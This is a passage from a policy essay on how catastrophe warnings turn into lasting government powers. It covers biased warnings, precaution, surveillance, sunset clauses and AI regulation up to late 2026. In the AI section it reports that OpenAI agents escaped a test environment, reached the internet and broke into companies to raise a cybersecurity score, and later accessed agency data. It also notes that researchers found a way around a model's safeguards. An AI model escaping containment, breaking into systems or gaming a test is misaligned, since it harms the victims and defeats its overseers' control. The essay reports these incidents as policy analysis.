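The date at which an account ends can matter just as much. Someone writing about recombinant DNA in early 1978 would have found strict guidelines, a stalled revision and bills in both houses of Congress, and could have called this a clear example of a ratchet. By 1982 most of the rules were gone. An account of American climate regulation would have ended quite differently in 2024 than in 2026, and the ending may change again if the courts restore the EPA's finding.

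One famous exception is still enough to refute a universal claim. To learn how often warnings lead to lasting powers, researchers would have to start with a list of warnings compiled before the outcomes were known, such as the risk register that the British government has published since 2008, and follow every warning for the same number of years.

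## What the argument shows about a warning's truth and about policy

A legislator has to decide how to respond to a new catastrophe warning without waiting decades to see whether it was right. If the warning serves people who want power, that is some reason to discount it. But this is often not enough reason to reject action, because how sure anyone needs to be before acting depends on the size of the danger and the downsides of the proposed power. People who distrust such warnings often overlook this and go straight from discounting a warning to opposing action.

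### What a biased warning is worth

Suppose an agency investigates 1,000 possible dangers, of which 100 are real. If it issues warnings about 90 of the real dangers and 270 of the 900 false ones, 25% of its warnings are true. Hearing a warning from this agency should therefore raise our estimate of the probability that the danger is real from 10% to 25%.

If the agency gains so much from alarm that it announces 80% of the false dangers, it issues 720 false warnings along with the 90 true ones. A warning should then raise our belief that the danger is real to only about 11%.

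The critics are right that a motive to exaggerate makes a warning less informative, but the danger is still about as likely as it seemed before the agency spoke. The warning would be evidence against the danger only if the agency were more likely to announce a false danger than a real one, which is a much stronger accusation than bias.

The same reasoning gives extra weight to people who warn against their own interests, as the biologists did in 1974 when they asked for limits on their own experiments. If people in that position announce only 5% of false dangers, two-thirds of their warnings will be right. (The biologists' warning turned out to be among the other third.)

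Nobody knows whether the true rate of false announcements is nearer 30% or 80%, and Hansen and Tickner's review of alleged false alarms cannot settle the question. Direct evidence about the danger usually matters more. If a measurement is eight times as likely when the danger is real as when it is not, someone who put the danger at 11% after the biased warning should raise that to 50%, and someone who never heard the warning should reach 47%.

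### Doubting the problem because of the remedy

People also discount warnings because they dislike the proposed remedy, which is a worse reason. In *Solution Aversion*, Campbell and Kay (2014) tested this in four studies, three on the environment and one on crime. In one experiment, 22% of Republicans who read about a climate remedy involving taxes or regulation agreed that the world would warm as much as scientists expected. Among Republicans who read about new technology promoted through the free market, 55% agreed, according to IFLScience's *Scientific Denial Caused by Unpalatable Solutions*. The remedy made no difference among Democrats.

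Liberals showed a similar pattern on crime. Bangor Daily News' *Why free marketeers don't accept climate science* (2014) reports that they expressed more concern about violent intruders when they read that gun control would reduce such violence than when they read that it would increase it. Troy Campbell told Duke Today (2014) that "the cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem".

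A remedy can be evidence of its proposer's motives, but not of how fast the planet is warming. The 33-point gap among Republicans may not be typical. The researchers said that larger samples would give a clearer picture, according to *Denying problems when we don't like the political solutions* (2014), and direct replications appear to be scarce.

If the effect is real, people who dislike regulation can misuse the public-choice argument as a respectable reason for a doubt they would have had anyway. Those who like regulation may be tempted to believe a warning because of the law it would justify. One precaution is to write down how likely the danger seems before reading the proposed responses.

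### When a power is worth granting

A simple rule is to grant a power when it would reduce the expected loss from a catastrophe by more than the power's ordinary cost plus the expected harm from its abuse. The expected loss is the chance of the catastrophe times the damage it would do, and the expected harm is the chance of abuse times the damage the abuse would do.

Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, and an inspection agency would prevent one in five such catastrophes. The agency would ordinarily cost $10 billion, including the value of useful products that firms abandon because of it. There is also a 5% chance that a later government will use the agency against its opponents and do $400 billion of harm, which adds $20 billion to the expected cost. The agency is therefore worth creating only if it reduces the expected loss from catastrophes by more than $30 billion.

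If safeguards cut the chance of abuse from 5% to 2%, the total falls to $18 billion.

| Belief that the danger is real | Fall in expected loss | Without safeguards ($30bn) | With safeguards ($18bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, ignoring the warning | $20bn | Refuse | Grant |
| 11%, after the biased warning | $22bn | Refuse | Grant |
| 25%, after the better warning | $50bn | Grant | Grant |

Without safeguards, the legislature should create the agency only if it thinks the danger is more than 15% likely, so the decision depends on the quality of the warning. Safeguards lower the threshold to 9%, and the legislature should then create the agency even if it ignores the warning completely.

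A true warning can also lead to a bad law. If the agency would prevent only one catastrophe in twenty, it would reduce the expected loss by $12.5 billion at a belief of 25%, so the legislature should reject the agency with or without safeguards.

Waiting is sometimes better than deciding at once. If the legislature believes there is an 11% chance that the danger is real, creating the agency with safeguards has an expected net gain of about $4 billion. If a year's research would settle the question, and the delay would lose a tenth of the agency's benefit, then waiting gives an 11% chance of creating an agency worth $162 billion after costs and an 89% chance of spending nothing on one. The expected value of waiting is therefore about $18 billion, minus the cost of the research. This is the best argument for not acting now, but it depends on the evidence arriving before the catastrophe.

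For a new danger, people will have to guess most of these numbers. Estimates of the chance of abuse deserve as much suspicion as estimates of the chance of disaster, since people who warn of tyranny can exaggerate too. Money is also a poor measure of the harm of being locked up without trial. But the rule helps people see what they disagree about. Two legislators who argue about whether a warning is true may find that they agree about the danger but not about how far to trust the next government.

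### Sunstein's two principles

When nobody can put a probability on a danger, many environmental lawyers appeal to the precautionary principle. In its strong form, it puts the burden of proof on whoever creates a possible risk and requires regulation even if nobody can show that serious harm is likely. Cass Sunstein, who developed the theory of availability cascades with Timur Kuran, rejects this version in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003). He argues that it "leads in no direction at all" because every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk.

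The strong principle forbids approving the heart drug that would save 1,000 people a year and kill 50, because it may kill people. It also forbids keeping the drug off the market, because people will die of heart disease without it. The principle seems to give clear advice only if we consider just one of these risks.

In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein accepts that it makes sense to spend money, as a kind of insurance, to prevent a small chance of complete disaster. His *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle — and Managing Fear* (2005) turns this into an Anti-Catastrophe Principle for catastrophic risks whose probabilities nobody can estimate. In these cases, regulators may do best to follow maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

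For example, if a country allows a new technology, it might gain $100 billion or lose $5 trillion. If it restricts the technology, it might gain $60 billion or lose $200 billion. Maximin favours the restriction, and most people would probably agree. But maximin would also favour the restriction if the worst outcome of allowing the technology were a loss of $210 billion. The country would then give up a possible extra $40 billion to reduce its worst possible loss by $10 billion, however likely or unlikely either loss was.

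That is a good reason to keep the principle narrow. In *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein combines a narrow version with close attention to costs and benefits. A review essay, *Cost-Benefit Analysis Versus the Precautionary Principle*, agrees with much of his criticism but finds his alternatives deficient too, partly because they do not solve the problems of cost-benefit analysis.

Some lawyers already apply both ideas to AI. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that the precautionary principle and the right to life oblige states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. Tokson (2024) relies on maximin in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, but accepts that regulation could be unjustified if policymakers estimated that AI's uncertain benefits outweighed its uncertain harms. This concession is sensible, but it goes beyond maximin, which ignores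 benefits unless they affect the worst case.

Maximin is also much less useful when the remedy has a catastrophic worst case of its own.

### Surveillance, world government and lasting tyranny

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (both helpful and harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, some metal and a battery. In that case, governments could not have kept the method secret for long, or confiscated all the glass.

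Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless two things change. States would need to be able to stop almost any individual from committing a terrible crime, and the world would need a way to make states cooperate when the stakes are highest. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population. He calls the hypothesis an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

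The case for watching individuals rests on how many people might attack. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment. In a world of 8.3 billion people, that is more than 8,000 potential attackers. In his "High-tech Panopticon" scenario, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious behaviour, and officials can send a drone or the police. He estimates that the system would cost less than 1% of world output if the price fell to about $140 per person per year.

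Even a low error rate would also be a problem because the system would monitor so many people. If the software wrongly flagged only one innocent person in a thousand, it would flag 8.3 million of them, or about 1,000 for every real attacker. Officials would have to sort through them, and frightened officials might not do it carefully. Bostrom expects that after a few cities were destroyed, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

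Bostrom also argues that governments might have to build such a system before anyone could show a need for it, because a surveillance network takes years to build and a blogger could publish a recipe for mass murder tomorrow. A government could keep the system on standby, but Bostrom acknowledges that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", available to whoever took office next. He suggests requiring several independent bodies to consent before anyone could use the system.

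Bostrom told Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, that the article "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". The article gives no overall verdict, but it suggests starting with narrower measures, such as requiring background checks in some laboratories and letting only a few closely monitored companies manufacture DNA.

Bryan Caplan had described the opposite danger eleven years earlier, in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He argued that totalitarian governments controlled their populations well enough but did not last longer because they eventually came under leaders who no longer believed in the system. These leaders had often lost faith because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A totalitarian world government would leave no freer countries for comparison. Caplan therefore feared that "overblown doomsday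 worries" would become the reason for uniting the world under one government, which might later turn totalitarian.

Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within 1,000 years and last at least another 1,000. His estimate was 0.1% if the number of countries did not fall and 25% if it fell to one. Taken at face value, these figures mean that world government adds about 25 percentage points to the risk. If such a tyranny would be as bad as extinction, uniting the world would be worthwhile only if it reduced the risk of extinction by at least 25 points. If the tyranny would be a tenth as bad, a reduction of 2.5 points would be enough.

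Caplan, an economist, says these are his guesses. Others who take the danger seriously stress how hard it would be to bring about. According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a regime would have to dominate much of the world and then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance and political change. Ilya Somin, a law professor who shares Caplan's worry, wrote on The Volokh Conspiracy that the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two was far below 50%, even under a world government. Caplan wrote on Econlib in 2008 that he had never lost a night's sleep over the prospect.

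Bostrom and Caplan disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Caplan thought that better surveillance alone would do little to make tyranny last, because past regimes had frightened whole nations without it by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. He mainly feared political unification. He conceded that if humanity was doomed without decisive action, a small chance of totalitarianism would be "the lesser evil". Bostrom's narrower measures, such as monitoring DNA orders, would hardly help a tyrant run a police state. The hard questions are whether there are dangers that no narrow measure could stop, and whether governments should prepare for them before anyone has found one.

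A commenter on Caplan's post pointed out that people who warn of catastrophes ask for very different things. Asteroid watchers wanted a few tens of millions of dollars for telescopes and computers. That request would pass the decision rule even if the danger were very unlikely, because telescopes give a future government almost no power to abuse.

### Do sunset clauses end anything?

A sunset clause should reduce the chance that a power is abused, because supporters have to win another vote to keep it. But the clause may also make the power easier to enact. *An Experimental Test of Sunset Clauses* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) cites earlier research suggesting that bills with sunset provisions are more likely to become law.

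Suppose legislators would pass half of all proposed emergency powers if they were permanent, and 80% if they expired every two years. If each renewal has a 90% chance of passing, 28% of the proposals will be in force after 20 years, compared with 50% without sunsets. If each renewal has a 97% chance, 59% will be. If legislators renew powers out of habit, sunset clauses can therefore leave a country with more emergency powers in the long run than it would have had without them.

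Israel's experience is close to the second case. It has been under a declared state of emergency since its founding in 1948. Each declaration lasts at most a year, but parliament can renew it indefinitely by a simple majority. *Permanent Emergency* reports that the court has limited the use of emergency regulations, but that renewal has become routine. In the United States, the National Emergencies Act required Congress to consider ending each emergency every six months. Congress ignored the requirement for more than 40 years, according to Democracy Journal's *Rebalancing National Security*.

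Some powers do lapse, as three Patriot Act powers and Section 702 did. In those cases, the expiry date probably mattered mainly because it gave an opportunity to opponents who already distrusted the people using the powers.

Systematic evidence on temporary laws is scarce. Ittai Bar-Siman-Tov, who has studied them, noted in an abstract on Election Law Blog "a dearth of empirical studies" of how legislatures use them. One of the larger studies examined American states from 1963 to 2022. Summarising it in *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, Quandt reports that the most consistent gains came from laws that put whole agencies up for renewal. He found that sunsets worked best when the threat of expiry was credible and renewal was a deliberate choice, and that otherwise they became "symbolic deadlines". Quandt works at the Cicero Institute, which publicised the research. Findings about state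 agencies also may not apply to emergency powers.

Legislators can also use a sunset clause to change a power without ending it. The Mercatus Center's *Sunset Legislation in the States* describes state sunset reviews as a bargaining tool that gives legislatures influence over agencies. Congress used the 2024 renewal of Section 702 in much the same way.

In *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny*, Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze (2022) argue that sunset clauses often disappoint partly because of ineffective drafting and problems with reviews. Gersen, who studied temporary laws passed after September 2001, saw a "potential political dark side" to them but still thought they should be the rule in some policy areas.

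### Rising majorities, narrow triggers and courts

The law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed a way to prevent routine renewal of emergency powers. His plan in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004) would let the executive act alone for a week or two after a terrorist attack. A majority of the legislature could then approve the emergency for two or three months. A two-month extension would require 60% of the vote, a second one 70%, and every later renewal 80%.

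Under Ackerman's scheme, in a legislature of 100 members, it would take 50 opponents to block the first approval, 41 to block the first renewal and 21 to block the third. In April 2026 the House extended Section 702 by 261 votes to 111. That was 70% of the votes cast, which would have been enough for a second renewal but not for a third.

Ackerman took inspiration from the Roman Republic, where an official who appointed a dictator could not choose himself and no dictator could serve for more than six months. Romans named about 90 dictators over 300 years, and none broke the time limit.

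Rising majorities suit emergency powers that should end soon, such as the detention of suspects after an attack, but are much less suitable for a danger that may last for decades. Under such a rule, just over a fifth of legislators could end a disease-monitoring programme in its first year, even if the disease was still spreading. It would make more sense to require rising majorities for powers to detain people or search their homes, and an ordinary vote every few years for inspections and monitoring. The Cato Institute proposes a simpler rule for the United States, under which emergencies would expire within about 20 days unless Congress approved them, and would then need its approval every year.

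A narrow trigger limits when officials may use a power at all. For example, a law could allow a quarantine only after two independent laboratories had confirmed a particular virus, and end it when cases fell below a set number. The trigger should depend on something that the officials who want the power do not control. The tariff emergencies of 2025 were possible because the law left it to the president to decide what counted as an emergency. But a trigger that waits for confirmed harm is no use against a catastrophe that arrives all at once. (Some critics of AI regulation would give inspection to private bodies or insurers instead, so that officials never held the power.)

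Judges are a less reliable check during a panic. In 1944 the US Supreme Court upheld the wartime removal of Japanese Americans from their homes, and Justice Hugo Black, a strong defender of civil liberties, wrote the opinion. Congress did not compensate the people interned until 1988, and the Court did not repudiate the decision until 2018. The tariff ruling of 2026 came much faster, but the justices had to decide only what a statute allowed, without having to tell a frightened public that it was safe.

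Ackerman would therefore have courts enforce the voting rules and make sure that officials treat detainees decently, rather than decide whether an emergency is real. He would also have the government fully compensate innocent people for their time in detention. Those payments would put part of the cost of an emergency power into the budget, where taxpayers could see it.

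## What warnings about AI have produced in law so far

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit group, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Unusually for a catastrophe warning, its signatories included people close to the source of the danger, among them Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, and the heads of three leading developers, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

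Governments have had three and a half years to respond to the warnings, and a few now require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report dangerous incidents. Most of the stronger American measures failed or ended soon after they began. The strongest use of federal power against an AI model came under a president who calls the fear of extinction a hoax.

### Fifteen months of compulsory reporting

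On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order that relied on the Defense Production Act, a law Congress passed in 1950 for the Korean War. Any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or planning to, had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, how it protected the model from theft, and the results of the model's safety tests. Owners also had to report any computing cluster that could perform 10²⁰ operations a second. At full theoretical speed, a cluster of that size would take about 12 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. No known model had used that much computing when Biden signed the order, so the reporting rule for models was aimed at future ones.

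The order entitled officials to information but did not let them stop a company from training or releasing anything. Tech groups still threatened to challenge it, and President Donald Trump scrapped it on his first day back in office in January 2025, according to the Washington news outlet NOTUS. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule for quarterly reports but never finished it.

Higgs could fairly point out that a wartime statute was still available 73 years later for a technology its drafters had never heard of. The statute survived, but Biden had begun this use of it, the reporting, with only a signature, and Trump ended it the same way. No large agency or group of suppliers had come to depend on the reporting.

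One small office, the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, outlasted the order. It was set up in November 2023, and in June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it a mission closer to the president's interest in security and competition. The office had no power to compel anyone, but bills now before Congress would build on it.

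### Europe's law and the proposed delay

The European Union's AI Act is at most partly a response to catastrophe warnings. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, two years before the extinction statement, mainly to govern uses such as hiring, lending and policing. Legislators later added duties for the most powerful general-purpose models and argued over them through 2023, when the warnings were in the news. That November, France, Germany and Italy tried and failed to replace the binding duties with codes of conduct.

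The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's executive order. The developer must assess and reduce that risk, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025. The Commission was due to gain power to enforce them a year later, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

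In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products to August 2028. Companies had complained about the cost and about technical standards that were not ready. The proposal kept the original dates for the main duties on the most powerful models, so it would delay the part of the law least motivated by fears of catastrophe.

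### One governor, two bills

The same California governor received two bills about catastrophic AI risk a year apart, which allows an unusually close comparison. The first, SB 1047, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to be able to shut them down completely, hire outside auditors every year, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage. Most of the large developers opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, arguing that it singled out the largest models even if they weren't used in risky settings.

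On 29 September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53. It applies in full to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state, and they may not punish employees who warn of such risks. The largest fine is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company that the full rules cover.

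A company can obey California's SB 53 without having a good plan. Elon Musk has often warned that superintelligence could end humanity, but his company xAI published only a general document with little detail. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026), a legal researcher who favours federal regulation, sees no realistic way for California to make xAI say more. Bullock still thinks the state was right to begin with a light law.

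New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a stricter bill than California's, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to bring it much closer to California's. The New York law requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has since added a requirement for outside audits. Because developers will pay the auditors, Bullock expects the auditors to compete to give them as little trouble as possible.

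The states tended to require by law what large developers already did voluntarily. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state and foreign rules up to June 2026, finds that the most demanding state proposals failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. These laws would probably not exist without the warnings, since they are written around catastrophic risk. But the warnings did not persuade Newsom to sign the stronger bill.

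### When the forecasts became demonstrations

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic revealed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its own AI agents had escaped a closed testing environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two companies, Modal Labs and the AI model host Hugging Face. The agents did this during a cybersecurity test, to get a higher score.

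Biden's order warned that a powerful model might help amateurs make weapons of mass destruction, find and exploit software flaws automatically, or escape human control through deception. In 2023 a sceptic could reasonably have called all three dangers speculative. By the summer of 2026 developers had demonstrated that models could find and exploit software flaws automatically, and the Hugging Face breach had shown that agents could get out of an environment meant to contain them. These events support the nearer and more specific warnings, but we cannot infer from them how likely extinction is.

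They also help separate the effect of a warning from the effect of an event. For more than 14 months after Biden's order ended, the Trump administration heard much the same warnings as its predecessor and focused on removing rules. Its tone changed within weeks of the Mythos announcement. Bullock writes that officials even considered compulsory licensing before release, as the Food and Drug Administration requires for drugs. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, cited Mythos as her reason for backing a compromise bill with a Republican. After the July breach, another Democrat, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

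This fits Wiener's argument about catastrophes nobody has lived through. Officials had ignored a description of the danger but responded to an example of it, even though nobody had died.

### A voluntary order and a compulsory letter

The administration's first formal response was mild. In May 2026 it drafted an order asking developers for 90 days' access to their most advanced models before release. Industry complained of overregulation, and Trump cancelled the signing. According to Fortune (2026), he did not want anything to "get in the way of that lead" over China. The order he signed on 2 June asked for only about a month of access, as Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports.

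*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, covers cyber capabilities and never mentions extinction. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Under one clause, nothing in the same section authorises compulsory licensing of new models, and another clause leaves every agency's existing legal powers unchanged.

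The second clause soon mattered more than the first. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use its Mythos or Fable models. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone, including American customers.

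Officials acted after an American company told them that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The law firm does not name the company, so whether the company stood to gain is unclear. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models had them too.

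The letter relied on a 2018 export-control law and on rules meant to keep technology from the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself as something it could control, and it had said in guidance from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export. A bill to give the department authority over remote access was still before Congress, which suggests that many legislators thought the department lacked that authority. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued.

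The government never published the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reports that some people suspected officials of targeting Anthropic, because the Department of War had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in February and no other developer had received such an order. Nobody has established that this was the motive. But a secret order against one company, with no hearing, is the kind of action critics of emergency government worry about, and it is hard for outsiders to tell whether such an order is proper or abusive.

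On 26 June Lutnick exempted some trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos. Four days later he withdrew the requirement for both Mythos and Fable, ending the dispute. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) called it an 18-day standoff.

The withdrawal did not settle whether Commerce has the authority it claimed, so a later secretary may try again. The episode may also have put pressure on developers to comply with voluntary requests. On the day of the first exemptions, another developer announced that it would release its new models only to a small group at first, because the government had asked it to. It might have agreed anyway, but a request is harder to refuse two weeks after the same government has forced a competitor to switch off its best products.

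Public fear, the middle step in the causal chain, played little part in this episode. A few officials became alarmed and used an old statute. The episode supports Higgs's view that the powers governments already hold are the ones to watch, but it ended within three weeks.

### The warnings of September

In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition urging the US government to support an international system that could slow AI development. They wrote that competition made it impossible for any company to slow down alone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that his company had helped shape the wording. Like the biologists of 1974, the signatories asked for limits on their own work, but a limit that also binds competitors puts a company at much less of a disadvantage than one it accepts alone.

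An Anthropic researcher resigned over fears of AI getting out of control. By 10 September, three senators, including the majority leader, John Thune, were negotiating a safety bill that the resignation had largely motivated, according to anonymous sources cited in LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. This is one of the clearest links between a warning and a proposed federal law, though the negotiations have yet to produce a statute.

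Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that President Trump responded to the warning by calling the issue a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies. House Speaker Mike Johnson called the fears overstated and thought the companies could police themselves. Senator Thom Tillis, a fellow Republican, rejected the word "hoax" but also wanted the industry to write the first rules.

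On 19 September Trump announced that he was forming an "AI Force" and would not allow a slowdown, according to CBS News' *Trump vows to form "AI Force"*. Unlike Mencken's politician, he told people there was nothing to fear, while claiming ample power over the industry.

Trump and Johnson also warned of a catastrophe, losing to China. Johnson gave it as his reason for opposing a moratorium, and Trump had given it in May as his reason for cancelling the stronger order. In Washington this year, this fear has done more to prevent rules on AI developers than the fear of extinction has done to create them. A lead over a rival is easy to picture, and the companies that would bear the cost of regulation have an incentive to agree that the lead is in danger.

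### The accord of 29 September

Trump and Johnson summoned the industry's leaders to the White House, where the leaders signed an accord with Trump on 29 September. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the signatories as the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president, and Musk. Each company agreed to strengthen its internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them, and have a board committee read the auditor's reports.

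Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means nobody can enforce it in court. Some of the companies were already doing part of what they promised. The president also planned a committee of about ten people to oversee the industry. The accord left open the possibility of making its steps law later. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as an instruction to companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

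The same day, Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI, according to Compton's *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The order gave officials no new authority over developers.

*White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. That month the same news site had reported that OpenAI agents had accessed data at the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and had tried to hack an Education Department website. The day before the accord, OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Incidents were continuing, but the official response was weaker than in June, when the Commerce Department had effectively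 shut down two models over a reported flaw. One possible reason is that the June letter had shown officials how disruptive it could be to force companies to comply. The approaching elections and the industry's importance to the stock market may also have mattered.

### The bills in Congress

Congress has taken up several proposals that would create lasting powers, and has passed none of them.

The most developed proposal began in June as a discussion draft by Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. Its 45 sections covered subjects from schools to cybersecurity. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, they introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill focused on frontier models, the most capable ones. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists its main requirements as published risk plans, independent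 audits and reports of serious incidents, with heavier duties for larger developers.

For critics who fear a ratchet, these duties matter less than who could change them. Under the June draft, CAISI would have become a regulator outside its parent agency, with broad authority to write rules for audits and to license the auditors. Bullock regards this as the draft's main strength, because officials could turn vague duties into exact ones. The same authority could also let officials expand a narrow law without another vote. But the draft's enforcement powers were weaker than a critic might expect. CAISI could punish a developer for failing to hire an auditor, but a developer that ignored the auditor's advice might face no penalty.

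The FRONTIER Act would also block state laws on AI development for three years, after which states would regain their authority unless Congress voted to extend the ban. Some safety advocates and Democrats dislike the bill because of this ban. The White House wants to go further. In 2025 it supported a ban on most state AI laws, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1, and that December Trump signed an order against state laws he considered too burdensome. Blocking state laws uses federal power to reduce state power, so government power can grow at one level while shrinking at another.

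Two other bills would do more. One, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have the Energy Department test advanced models for dangers including loss of control. The other, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require a "kill switch" in the most powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. It would create by statute a power much like the one Commerce improvised in June.

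Neither party had united behind a plan by the autumn. Senate Republicans held their weekly policy lunch on 15 September, at the height of the warnings, and several of them told Roll Call that the group had not discussed AI regulation in depth. According to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), the only measure Congress could plausibly have passed before the elections was a weak one on AI's electricity costs.

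### Powers that came from other fears

Some of the firmest government controls on AI have little to do with extinction. Because of military rivalry, American companies have needed a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, seven months before the extinction statement. Trump has loosened some of these limits but kept the system. In January 2025 the Biden administration added the "AI diffusion" rule, which would have extended licensing to many more countries and to the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most advanced models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind that rule.

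The main federal statute, the Take It Down Act of May 2025, was a response to sexual images. It criminalized publishing intimate pictures of people without their consent, including pictures made with AI, and gave websites 48 hours to remove them after a complaint. Only two members of the House voted against it. In January 2026 the Senate passed another bill, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people who make them, according to a legislative tracker by the law firm Steptoe (2026).

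Warnings about harm to children have a similar advantage in the states. California passed a law on companion chatbots in 2025 after parents blamed such programs for their teenagers' suicides. Even the White House plan to stop states from regulating AI development would let them keep enforcing general laws that protect children, according to Biometric Update. Fears about jobs have so far produced much weaker proposals, such as the section on access to labour market data in the Trahan–Obernolte draft.

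The deepfake and chatbot laws address harms to identifiable victims, whom legislators can invite to a hearing, and chip controls are aimed at an identifiable enemy. The risk of extinction has no such victims or enemy, which may be why legislators who accept the warning have found it so hard to turn into a statute.

### Size, scope and authority

| Measure | What it requires or asks | Position in December 2026 |
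|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, October 2023 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations must report to the Commerce Department | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, August 2024 | Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce systemic risks | In force, though the Commission proposed delaying other parts |
| California SB 1047, 2024 | Safety plans, audits and the ability to shut a model down | Newsom vetoed it |
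| California SB 53, 2025 | Large developers must publish risk plans and report incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | Much the same as SB 53 | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois's AI safety act, 2026 | Adds outside audits | Was not yet in effect in July |
| Trump's order, June 2026 | Asks developers for up to 30 days' early access | Voluntary |
| Commerce's letter, June 2026 | Anthropic needed a licence for any foreign user | Commerce withdrew it after 18 days |
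| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Would require risk plans, audits and incident reports | Congress has not passed it |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Six companies promise controls and audits | Voluntary |

The increase in the size of government is close to zero. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, about one dollar in every 70,000 that the federal government spends. Most of the cost of the state laws falls on developers, but writing a safety plan is cheap for a company that spends billions of dollars on computing.

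The scope of government has grown more. When the extinction statement appeared, no American state required AI developers to explain how they would avoid a catastrophe. Three states have since passed laws requiring this, and the European Union has one too. If these laws last, adding to them will be easier for legislators than passing the first one was.

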